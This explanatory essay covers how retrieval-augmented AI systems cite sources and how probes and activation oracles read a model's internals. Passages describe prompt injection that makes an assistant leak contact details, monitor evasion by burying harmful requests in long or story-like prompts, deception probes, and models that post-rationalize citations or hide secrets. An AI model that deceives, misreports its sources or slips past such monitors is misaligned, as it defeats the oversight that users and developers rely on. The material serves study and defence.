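The usual way to produce such a link is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. People can't easily inspect or correct the many facts stored in a model's weights, so the researchers connected a model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, which people could read, and could replace without retraining the model.

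A RAG system first splits its documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. The insurer would probably split its policies at clause boundaries, because a split in the wrong place could separate an exclusion from the exception that follows it.

Next, a neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. When the customer asks her question, a second encoder turns it into a vector too. The software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products to get a score. Training adjusts the vectors so that a question and a passage that answers it score well together. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the question is (0.9, 0.2) and the clause on gradual leaks is (0.8, 0.1), the clause scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A clause on storm damage at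 (0.1, 0.9) scores only 0.27, so it ranks lower. Many systems then use a slower, more accurate model to reorder the top results.

The software puts the best few passages into the prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer. Systems differ in how they add the citations. Some write the answer first and then search for documents that agree with it. Others supply the documents first but still match citations to the answer afterwards. A third group has the model cite its sources as it writes. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) that citations added afterwards can't reflect how the model reached its answer. Citations that the model writes itself might reflect this, but they aren't guaranteed to.

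Retrieval improves accuracy. Lewis and colleagues tested a 400-million-parameter model that could look things up on a standard set of questions from real users, and it got 44.5 percent exactly right, compared with 34.5 percent for an 11-billion-parameter model answering from memory. In a separate task, human evaluators compared 452 pairs of texts. They judged the version written with retrieval more factual in 42.7 percent of cases and the version written without it more factual in 7.1 percent.

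The same experiments also showed that a RAG system doesn't always need its documents. When no retrieved passage contained the right answer, the system still gave it 11.8 percent of the time, from clues in the passages or from its own weights. One of the designs in the paper even made this visible, because it ran the model on each passage separately and averaged the results:

P(next token) ≈ sum over passages of P(passage | question) × P(next token | question, passage, text so far)

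Since every passage had its own term in the sum, the researchers could see which one mattered for each token. When the system began to write the title *The Sun Also Rises*, a passage mentioning the novel dominated. After the first token of the title, the passages became about equally important, which suggested that the model could finish the title by itself. The researchers gave the same model the beginning of the title without any documents, and it completed the title. Systems that put all the passages into one prompt, as is now common, don't produce this breakdown.

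Retrieval can also fail before the model writes anything. TAIRC's *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is*, a research overview, gives the example of an outdated guidance page that uses the same terms as the current rule and is retrieved instead. Small typing errors in a question can also change the results. Models tend to use a passage less when it is in the middle of a long prompt than when it is at the beginning or end, and passages that are on topic but don't answer the question can make the answer worse. The insurer might therefore improve its assistant by showing it fewer clauses.

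### Truth, support and cause

The refusal that cites clause 14 raises three questions. Does the insurer owe the customer for her floor? Does clause 14 support the refusal? And did clause 14 cause the model to refuse? The second question is about groundedness, the degree to which the supplied documents support an answer, and the third is about faithfulness.

An answer can be well grounded and still be false. If the customer had paid for an add-on that covers slow leaks, and the search missed it, clause 14 would fully support the refusal, but the refusal would be wrong. A true answer can also be badly grounded, for example if its link leads to the clause on storm damage.

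An unfaithful citation is harder to notice when the answer is true and grounded. The model may have arrived at a refusal through patterns learned from other insurance texts, and then picked the clause that matched. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful only if the document was among those supplied, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The customer can't see whether the document had that effect.

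The customer mainly needs the answer about her claim to be true, and she may not care how the model reached it. The insurer has more reason to care what caused the answer. If the assistant relies on clause 14, the insurer can change the assistant's behaviour by changing the clause, but if it refuses because of a learned tendency, it may keep refusing after the insurer has deleted the exclusion.

### What happened when lawyers' tools cited their sources

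Legal research is a demanding test of the first two questions, because lawyers need both a correct answer and an authority for it. After a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, legal database companies presented retrieval as the remedy. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. The peer-reviewed version (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*. The researchers registered their 202 questions before testing, so they couldn't later pick ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general questions of law, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law,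 22 contained a false assumption, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion.

People with legal training marked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. This definition is broader than the everyday meaning, which suggests something invented. An answer was accurate if it was correct and properly cited, and incomplete if the tool refused, didn't address the question or gave no source for its main claims. Another marker re-marked 48 answers without seeing the first marks and agreed with 85.4 percent of them.

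| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 words |

Without any documents, GPT-4 hallucinated on 43 percent of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore seems to have helped, though the size of the benefit is uncertain because the tools differ in other ways too. The Westlaw tool is perhaps the fairest comparison because it appeared to run on GPT-4, and it still hallucinated on a third of the questions.

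Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because so many of its answers were incomplete. Of its complete answers, about 46 percent were hallucinated, compared with 44 percent for Westlaw and 21 percent for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. If every claim has a 3 percent chance of being wrong, an answer with five claims has a 14 percent chance of containing an error, and one with ten claims has a 26 percent chance. Westlaw's answers were long, so they had more chances to include an error and left lawyers with more to check.

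Many of the errors came with a citation to a real case. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land as in force, and cited the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court had struck it down. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, the tool supplied a real case that another judge had decided. LexisNexis could still defend its slogan, because both links led to real documents. A reader who only checks that the case exists would miss both errors, and Magesh and colleagues argue that this makes them potentially more dangerous than invented cases.

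Missing citations could also mislead. The Westlaw tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the tool added citations in a second pass and left out cases that Westlaw's database marks as no longer good law. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers from bad authorities removed citations from the claims that most needed checking.

LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that the original version of the study compared unlike products, because instead of Westlaw's main research tool it tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a library of practical guides. The objection was fair, although Magesh and colleagues say Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the main tool. The company granted access after the first results came out, and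 the table includes the tool.

The study's age is now the bigger problem, because the researchers ran their questions between March and May 2024 and LexisNexis released a second-generation product soon after they finished testing the first. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in reading the study for this reason, and the site's other article reports fairly consistent improvement from one generation of models to the next. The percentages are too old to use for choosing a product in 2026, but the study is still good evidence that a system can link to real documents every time and still misreport what is in them.

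The problem extends beyond law. TAIRC cites a 2023 audit by Liu, Zhang and Liang of four search engines that write answers with citations. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 percent of the sentences, and 74.5 percent of the citations supported their sentence. The first figure is lower partly because a sentence can have no citation. These numbers are even older than the legal ones, and the products have changed since.

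### Letting software check the support

The insurer can't have a lawyer review every reply, so it might add an automatic groundedness check. The usual tool is a natural language inference model, a classifier that predicts whether a passage implies a statement. The insurer could use this model as an output guardrail and hold back any reply that the cited clause doesn't support.

Researchers summarise the results of such checks with two numbers. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statements, and citation recall is the share of statements that have proper support. Suppose the assistant writes four sentences. It says that the customer has a home policy, that she reported a leak and that the leak damaged her floor, each with a correct citation. Then it says, without a citation, that the policy doesn't cover the damage. Precision is 100 percent and recall is 75 percent,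 although the sentence about coverage, the only one she wanted, has no support.

Wallat and colleagues found real answers with the same weakness. Someone asked how long a character called Gabby spends in a coma in *The Choice*. The system cited several documents for the title, which was already in the question, and none for the answer, three months. The researchers also found that the cited statements were often only a word or two long, such as "novel" or "tallest". A checker then has to work out the full claim before looking for support, and may guess wrong.

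A groundedness check also doesn't test whether the supplied documents are the right ones. If the search missed the customer's add-on, the checker would pass the refusal because it agrees with clause 14. This problem is worse in law, where a passage can support a statement word for word but come from a court that has no authority over the question. For this reason, Magesh and colleagues define "grounded" more strictly than most computer scientists do, and require that the cited authority apply to the question. They decided against letting AI tools grade their own answers.

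These systems may struggle most with questions that the documents can't answer. TAIRC describes a 2025 benchmark with six kinds of unanswerable request, including vague questions and questions about things outside the database. No configuration the researchers tested was best on every dataset at both answering valid questions and declining unanswerable ones. An insurer that tunes its assistant only on questions with known answers may teach it to answer from clause 14 even when that clause doesn't apply.

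### Did the model use the document it cited?

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained specifically to answer from documents and cite them. They asked it questions from the collection of real user questions that Lewis and colleagues had used, supplied five Wikipedia passages each time, and recorded its cited answer. Then they took a statement for which the model had cited a source, typically a few tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document, where it had no context. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document for that statement.

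How often the model cited an altered document depended on which document the researchers chose. When they added the words to a random document, the model cited it in 12 percent of cases. The figure rose to 57 percent for documents that the model had picked out as relevant but hadn't cited, and was 55 percent for those it had already cited for something else. The model first picks out relevant documents, which may be why it rarely cited the random ones. Once a document had passed that stage, containing the right words was often enough for the model to cite it.

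The figure of "up to 57%" unfaithful citations in the paper's abstract is the highest of three results from one model, not the share of all citations that are unfaithful. It covers only the cases in which the original statement reappeared in the second answer, which happened 63 to 70 percent of the time. It also measures how often the model accepted a planted decoy, rather than how often its ordinary citations name the wrong source.

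The test also assumes that adding the words doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, a weakness Wallat and colleagues partly acknowledge. The model read the altered document before it answered the second time, so the planted words might have influenced it a little, and citing that document would then be less unfaithful than it looks. The experiment is good evidence that this model sometimes cites by matching words, but to show what caused a particular answer, a researcher would have to remove documents and see whether the answer changes.

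### Finding the cause by taking documents away

Suppose the insurer's assistant received ten documents before it refused the claim. They included clause 14, which it cited, and a note saying that the customer had made two other claims last year, which it didn't cite. With all ten documents in the prompt, the model gives the words of its refusal a probability of 0.80. Removing only clause 14 lowers that probability to 0.78, while removing only the note lowers it to 0.20.

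The citation therefore points to the wrong cause of the refusal. Clause 14 does support the refusal, so the refusal would pass a groundedness check, and a customer who read the clause would probably accept it. But the model would have refused almost as readily without the clause, and probably wouldn't have refused without the note.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a general method. It distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to write it. Ordinary citations are meant to show support, whereas ContextCite is designed to find causes. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, a search for support may find nothing, but a search for causes should find the misread sentence.

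Removing one document at a time is practical for ten documents, but ContextCite usually works with single sentences, and a prompt may contain hundreds. The method instead makes a few dozen versions of the context, each time keeping or removing every sentence at random with equal probability. For each version, it computes the probability that the model would give to its original answer, so the model doesn't have to write a new one.

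It then fits a simple equation to the results. If *p* is the probability of the original answer, and *v* for each of the *d* sentences is 1 when the sentence stays and 0 when it goes, the equation is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*<sub>d</sub>*v*<sub>d</sub>

The left side uses the logit of the probability because a sum can fall outside the range 0 to 1, and a logit can take any value. Each weight *w* estimates how much its sentence contributed to the answer, and *b* is the logit that the equation predicts when every sentence is removed.

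In the insurer's example, we remove whole documents instead of sentences. The logit is 1.39 with everything in place, 1.27 without clause 14 and −1.39 without the note, so clause 14 gets a weight of about 0.12 and the note about 2.77. The equation predicts that if both were missing, the logit would be 1.39 − 0.12 − 2.77, or about −1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.18.

In one of their examples, Cohen-Wang and colleagues work out 98 weights from 32 measurements. That would normally be too few, but the method works because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. Their fitting procedure, LASSO, adds a penalty for the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The result is a sparse model, in which only a few sentences matter.

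Random removal also deals better with repetition. Suppose a leaflet in the prompt repeats clause 14. Removing either one alone would hardly change the answer, because the other is still there, so somebody who tested one document at a time would conclude that neither mattered. A random version leaves out both about a quarter of the time, and the answer's probability then drops, so both get some weight. The equation would still wrongly predict a noticeable drop from removing only one. The insurer's figure of 0.78 counts against clause 14 only if nothing else in the prompt repeats the clause.

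The researchers tested ContextCite with two small open models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. They checked whether removing the highest-scoring sentences made the answer less probable, and whether the scores predicted the effect of other random removals. With only 32 random versions of the context, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including one that removed sentences one at a time and one that used the model's attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on the others.

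ContextCite can also help check whether an answer is grounded in its sources. A model judged the accuracy of its answers better when it saw only the most influential sentences and was asked whether its statement followed from them than when it reread the whole context. In tests with planted instructions, such as a web page with text instructing the model to ignore its task, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the single most influential source more than 95 percent of the time. An insurer that lets customers upload documents could use it to find such instructions.

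But ContextCite needs the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, and a company that rents a model may not get them. Each random version of the context also requires another run of the model. The insurer would be more likely to use ContextCite on a disputed claim or a weekly sample than on every reply.

### Causes that work only together

An equation that adds up separate contributions fits badly when two documents matter only in combination. *RUBEN* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for such cases that looks for the smallest sets of documents whose presence always leads to a given kind of output.

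One demonstration of RUBEN uses an assistant that answers questions about finance and is instructed never to give out contact details, in case somebody has planted a false phone number on a web page. The user asks for a bank's customer service number, then edits two of the retrieved pages to include instructions to ignore the restriction. With a weaker model, RUBEN finds a single rule: the assistant gives out a number whenever both edited pages are in the prompt, but not when only one is. With stronger models, RUBEN finds no rule, so the restriction held.

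A set of documents counts as a rule only if the output appears with that set alone and with every larger set that contains it. The software therefore starts with all the documents and works down to smaller sets. If the output disappears when only documents 1, 3 and 4 are in the prompt, no smaller set drawn from those three can be a rule, so the software can skip them all. Skipping sets matters because the number of combinations doubles with each added document. Five documents have 32 combinations, and twenty have more than a million.

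The result is easier to act on than a list of scores. If the insurer learned that clause 14 and the note on file produce a refusal only when they appear together, it would know which combination to fix. However, the paper demonstrates a tool and doesn't report how accurate its rules are. Rorseth and colleagues also warn that the rules may differ between runs, because the model's output is partly random.

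### What citations do to trust

Few customers will run experiments like these. Most will see a link and decide whether to believe the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) studied that decision with 303 people recruited online. Each participant asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from GPT-4 and were cut to at most three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. For about half of those who saw citations, the links were chosen at random from those for earlier participants' questions.

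Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation raised trust about as much as five. According to the abstract, even random citations increased trust. Other writers often repeat this finding, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the rest. In the statistical model, having a citation raised the rating by 0.39 points, but if the citation was random, the rating fell by 0.27, which leaves random citations only about 0.13 points ahead of none. The paper doesn't report a direct test of that difference. It also treats some 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

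Participants could see a link's web address by hovering over it, but they did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10 percent. Those who checked gave lower ratings. Ding and colleagues describe this as a decrease in trust when people check, but the experiment didn't assign anyone to check, so participants may well have checked because they already doubted the answer. Answers with random citations that participants had checked scored 7.55, which wasn't significantly different from the score for answers with no citations. Checking a random link also didn't noticeably reduce participants' trust in later answers.

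The software found the valid citations in this experiment by searching Google for pages that matched an answer it had already written, so none of those pages could have influenced the answer. Every citation in the study was therefore unfaithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition, including the relevant ones that earned the most trust. Participants could not tell this from the screen, and opening every page would only have shown them whether the pages supported the answer.

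### What the customer can check

The insurer's customer can still use her link to read clause 14, notice that it excludes leaks "over a period of weeks", and argue that her plumber found a sudden burst. A human claims handler can then judge her argument without knowing anything about neural networks, because the dispute is about the policy, which both of them can read. Without sources, she would have to find the clause herself or take the assistant's word for it.

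Her check is limited to what the insurer retrieved, and she can't see what the search left out. TAIRC recommends that institutions keep the original question, any rewritten version of it, the documents searched and their versions, the passages supplied, and the model and its settings. An investigator could use this record to discover that the search had missed her add-on. If the developer also provided probabilities, the investigator could test whether the note on file had caused the refusal by removing it.

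Even that experiment would treat the model as a closed box, looking only at the documents that go in and the answer that comes out. It might show that the note affected the answer far more than the clause did, but not whether the model had classified the customer as a fraud, confused her earlier claims with this one, or learned a pattern in training that nobody has a name for. Each of these would need a different fix and would affect different customers in the future.

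## What can be learned from a few signals inside the model?

Suppose an investigator thinks the note about two earlier claims may have made the insurer's assistant treat the customer as a possible fraudster. The developer has the model's weights, so it can search the activations for signs of suspicion toward the customer without understanding the whole model. But it has to decide in advance what to look for, and a positive result can mean several different things.

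### How a linear probe works

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. To train one that detects suspicion of fraud, the developer collects a few thousand claims conversations, about half of them with files that contain signs of fraud. The developer labels the conversations with such files 1 and the rest 0, then runs the model on each conversation and saves the activations from one layer at one position, such as the last token before the reply. This produces a labeled list of numbers, *h*, for each conversation.

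The probe has one weight for each number in *h*, and *w* is the list of those weights. It also has a single number *b*, the bias, which moves every score up or down. Its output is

sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

The dot stands for the same multiplying and adding that a retrieval system uses to score passages. The sigmoid turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, which the developer can read as a probability. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If *w* is (2, −1), *b* is −0.5 and *h* is (1, 0.5), the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, and the sigmoid of 1.0 is about 0.73.

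Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. For the conversation above, the penalty is 0.31 if the file did point to fraud and 1.31 if it didn't. After training, the developer chooses a threshold. At 0.5 the probe flags this conversation, and at 0.9 it doesn't.

Anthropic's cascade of classifiers starts with a probe because running one takes little compute. In this example, the developer wanted to know about the model's suspicion, but the labels describe the customers' files. A probe that predicts the labels well may be detecting that suspicion or something simpler, such as the number of earlier claims on file.

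### Whether the model or the probe did the work

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied a version of this problem in grammar. Researchers had trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict whether each word in a sentence was a noun, a verb or another part of speech. The probes were right about 97 percent of the time. That accuracy alone does not show that ELMo's activations represented grammar, because a sufficiently powerful probe could get a high score by identifying each word from the activations and memorising its usual label.

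Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how much a probe can memorise. They randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, the same number as in the real task, and kept that label wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

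A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3 percent on the real task but 92.8 percent on the control task, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe's accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo because it did almost as well on meaningless labels.

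Selectivity can also change where researchers think a model represents something. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 points, compared with 26.0 on the first).

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because their random fixed labels make them unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible probe only memorises. This makes it hard to say how much selectivity is enough.

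Researchers still use the idea, and some now design the control around a particular shortcut. A chain of thought is the text a reasoning model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from such a chain would lead to a correct answer when copied elsewhere. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore also trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position.

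AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. The insurer's developer could similarly shuffle its fraud labels among customers with the same number of earlier claims, to check that the probe is detecting more than the number of claims.

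### Information that the model doesn't use

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. The activations might encode that the customer's file looks suspicious even if the model refuses her claim because of clause 14. To find out whether this information affected the refusal, the developer has to perform an intervention, which means changing the part of the activations that encodes it and checking whether the answer changes.

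Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, carried out many such interventions on Anthropic's Claude models. Their method for finding concepts in the activations, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates how a small change to an activation in a middle layer would affect the words the model produces, now or later in the text. It averages these effects over 1,000 texts to get a direction in the activations for every token in the model's vocabulary. An activation that is strong in the "spider" direction tends to make the model more likely to say "spider" at some point. The J-space is the part of the activations that a small number of these directions can describe.

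Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation alone, the model answered 6.

They repeated this with 50 questions that depend on an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the intended new answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A successful swap is good evidence that the model was using the concept, but a failed one is harder to interpret because the model may represent the concept in a way that doesn't match the direction for any single token.

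Another of their experiments shows that a model can contain information without using it for a given task. They gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. The model must have relied on some other representation of the language when it wrote. The J-lens detected "Spanish" about equally often in all of these tasks, so a probe that read the same signal would have seemed equally successful in each.

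Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much of what a probe detects affects the model's answers. For 90 questions, they built a probe for the unstated concept by averaging activations from prompts that implied it and subtracting the average over all the concepts. They then split each probe into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 percent of trials, which fell to 6 percent when they prevented the change from affecting the J-space in later layers.

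A detector can be useful without measuring the cause of a problem. A thermometer helps detect an infection even though fever doesn't cause infections. But if the fraud probe responds to something that merely accompanies suspicion, the developer can't eliminate the suspicion by removing that thing. The two may also stop occurring together when customers write about unfamiliar topics.

### Probes for deception

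If a model might be lying, what it says about itself is poor evidence, so a reliable signal of deception in its activations would be especially valuable. To train a probe to detect deception, developers need examples of the model lying. They can label a false statement as a lie only if they know the model wasn't simply mistaken, and the easiest way to know this is to instruct the model to lie.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed an approach of this kind in 2025. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) uses the same approach, with pairs of examples in which the model was told to be either honest or dishonest about the same fact. The study recorded activations for all but the last five tokens of the fact, in the hope of capturing the model's "intent" to continue truthfully or deceptively. In use,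 the probe scores every token of a response, including its reasoning, and averages the scores.

This approach assumes that a model's internal activity is similar when it lies about a simple fact on instruction and when it deceives strategically, misleading somebody to achieve a goal. The assumption is plausible, but a probe could instead learn to detect the instruction to lie. It would then fail in the cases that matter most, when nobody has told the model to deceive.

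Researchers have tried to rule out some of these shortcuts. *Caught in the Act* (2025) reports tests of linear deception probes on six models. In one test, the researchers remove the direction a probe uses, train another probe on what is left, and repeat to count how many separate directions can distinguish deceptive from honest text. A high count could mean the two kinds of text differ in many ways, some of which have little to do with deception.

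Another way to test a probe is to change the style of the text. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe for a model with about a billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.999 on clean data. The researchers then collected 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each of eight styles, including pirate talk, slang, poetry and sarcasm. They describe the probes as fragile. To find out whether narrow training data was the cause, they also trained probes on four of the styles and tested them on the other four. A probe that detects deception itself should pass these tests, because a lie is deceptive in any style. An AUROC of 0.999 on clean data is therefore little reason to rely on such a probe when customers write in styles that the training data didn't include.

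### What happened when Google prepared probes for Gemini

A probe on a commercial chatbot has to work on whatever users send. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on inputs that differed from the training data.

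The worst failures came from very long prompts. A basic linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 4 and each ordinary token scores −1. A request of 100 harmful tokens and 20 ordinary ones averages about 3.2, so the probe flags it. If an attacker hides the same 100 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt of otherwise harmless code, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 the code would score by itself.

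Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. A prompt of 900,000 tokens gives the probe 900,000 chances to make a mistake, and one mistakenly high score is enough for a false alarm. The researchers chose a design that takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest of those averages. This reduces the influence of a single odd token, while a short harmful passage still produces a high score.

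The table compares some of their results. An attention probe learns which tokens should count most in the average. The disguised attacks are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story.

| Detector | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks missed in long prompts | Attacks missed in multi-turn conversations | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
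| Attention probe, weighted average | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest scores only | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The third probe misses very few attacks but flags almost half of the harmless long prompts, which would make it useless in a commercial product. The selected probe handles long prompts well even though the researchers trained it only on short ones. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

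The selected probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns and more than two-fifths of the disguised ones. The paper reports an overall error of only 2.64 percent, a weighted figure in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. That weighting is sensible for a service whose users are nearly all harmless, but a buyer who saw only the overall figure would probably not guess how many disguised attacks the probe misses.

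Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with a language model in a cascade like Anthropic's, except that a very high probe score is enough on its own to flag a prompt. The language model decides only the uncertain cases, about 8 percent of the total in one configuration. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide. Google has since deployed probes against cyberattacks in Gemini, and the researchers say their findings informed that work. They also say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

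Banks are interested in internal monitoring too. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, a Risk.net podcast from October 2026, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos interviewed two quantitative analysts at Barclays about their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. A firm can monitor a model this way only if it can record the activations, which the insurer can't do with its rented model.

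### Whether sparse autoencoders do better

A probe needs labelled examples of something the developer already suspects. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into features without labels, so it might find things nobody thought to look for. Researchers also hoped its features would make probes more reliable. An ordinary probe can use every number in the activations, including ones that match the labels by accident, and limiting it to a few meaningful features might make it less likely to rely on those accidental matches.

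Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that this did not happen. They used 4,046 examples to train probes to recognise harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters. They then tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other datasets. These included harmful requests with unfamiliar jailbreaks and requests that only looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

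Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't learn the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features learned them and did well on similar data, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

The researchers suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case there was none for the autoencoder to find, or that the autoencoder may have missed one. Either way, the autoencoder was the wrong tool for this task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* similarly reports that adding autoencoders to a combination of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement.

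The autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues find a fault in their own data. The harmful and harmless examples came from different collections, and their formatting differed in small ways, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. A probe could have learned to detect brackets instead of harm. The researchers removed these differences before the comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probes too. They think they could have found the problem with simpler methods, given more time.

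Later results from Gemini also qualify these near-perfect scores. The 2025 test included new jailbreaks and new datasets, but the researchers avoided jailbreaks that added many tokens because these slowed their experiments. Input length turned out to be one of the main reasons probes failed on Gemini. A probe can therefore do very well on one kind of unfamiliar input and fail on another that the test left out.

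### Putting activations into words

Training a new probe for every suspicion is slow. An alternative is an activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them in ordinary language. The insurer's developer could ask one whether the assistant suspected the customer of fraud, then ask what else might have led to the refusal.

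Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by training copies of the models whose activations they wanted to read. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the software adds an activation from the other model. If *h* is the oracle's own activation at that point and *v* is the one to be read, the new activation is

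*h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. If *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5. If *v* is (0, 2), the software stretches it to (0, 5) before adding it, and the result is (3, 9). The stretching gives every activation a consistent size, whichever layer it came from.

The researchers trained each oracle on about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's instructions, such as what tone they required. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the ones whose activations it received.

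They then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One set of 20 models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, the model followed a hidden instruction encoded in its prompt. The oracle identified it 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method.

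These are clear improvements on difficult tests, but the oracle was still wrong about the secret word nearly four times out of five. Karvonen and colleagues say it often guesses wrong, and that it doesn't express uncertainty because they didn't train it to. An investigator who got a confident "yes, the model suspects fraud" would therefore need other evidence before believing it. Like a trained guardrail, the oracle is a neural network, so its answers come without an explanation of how it reached them.

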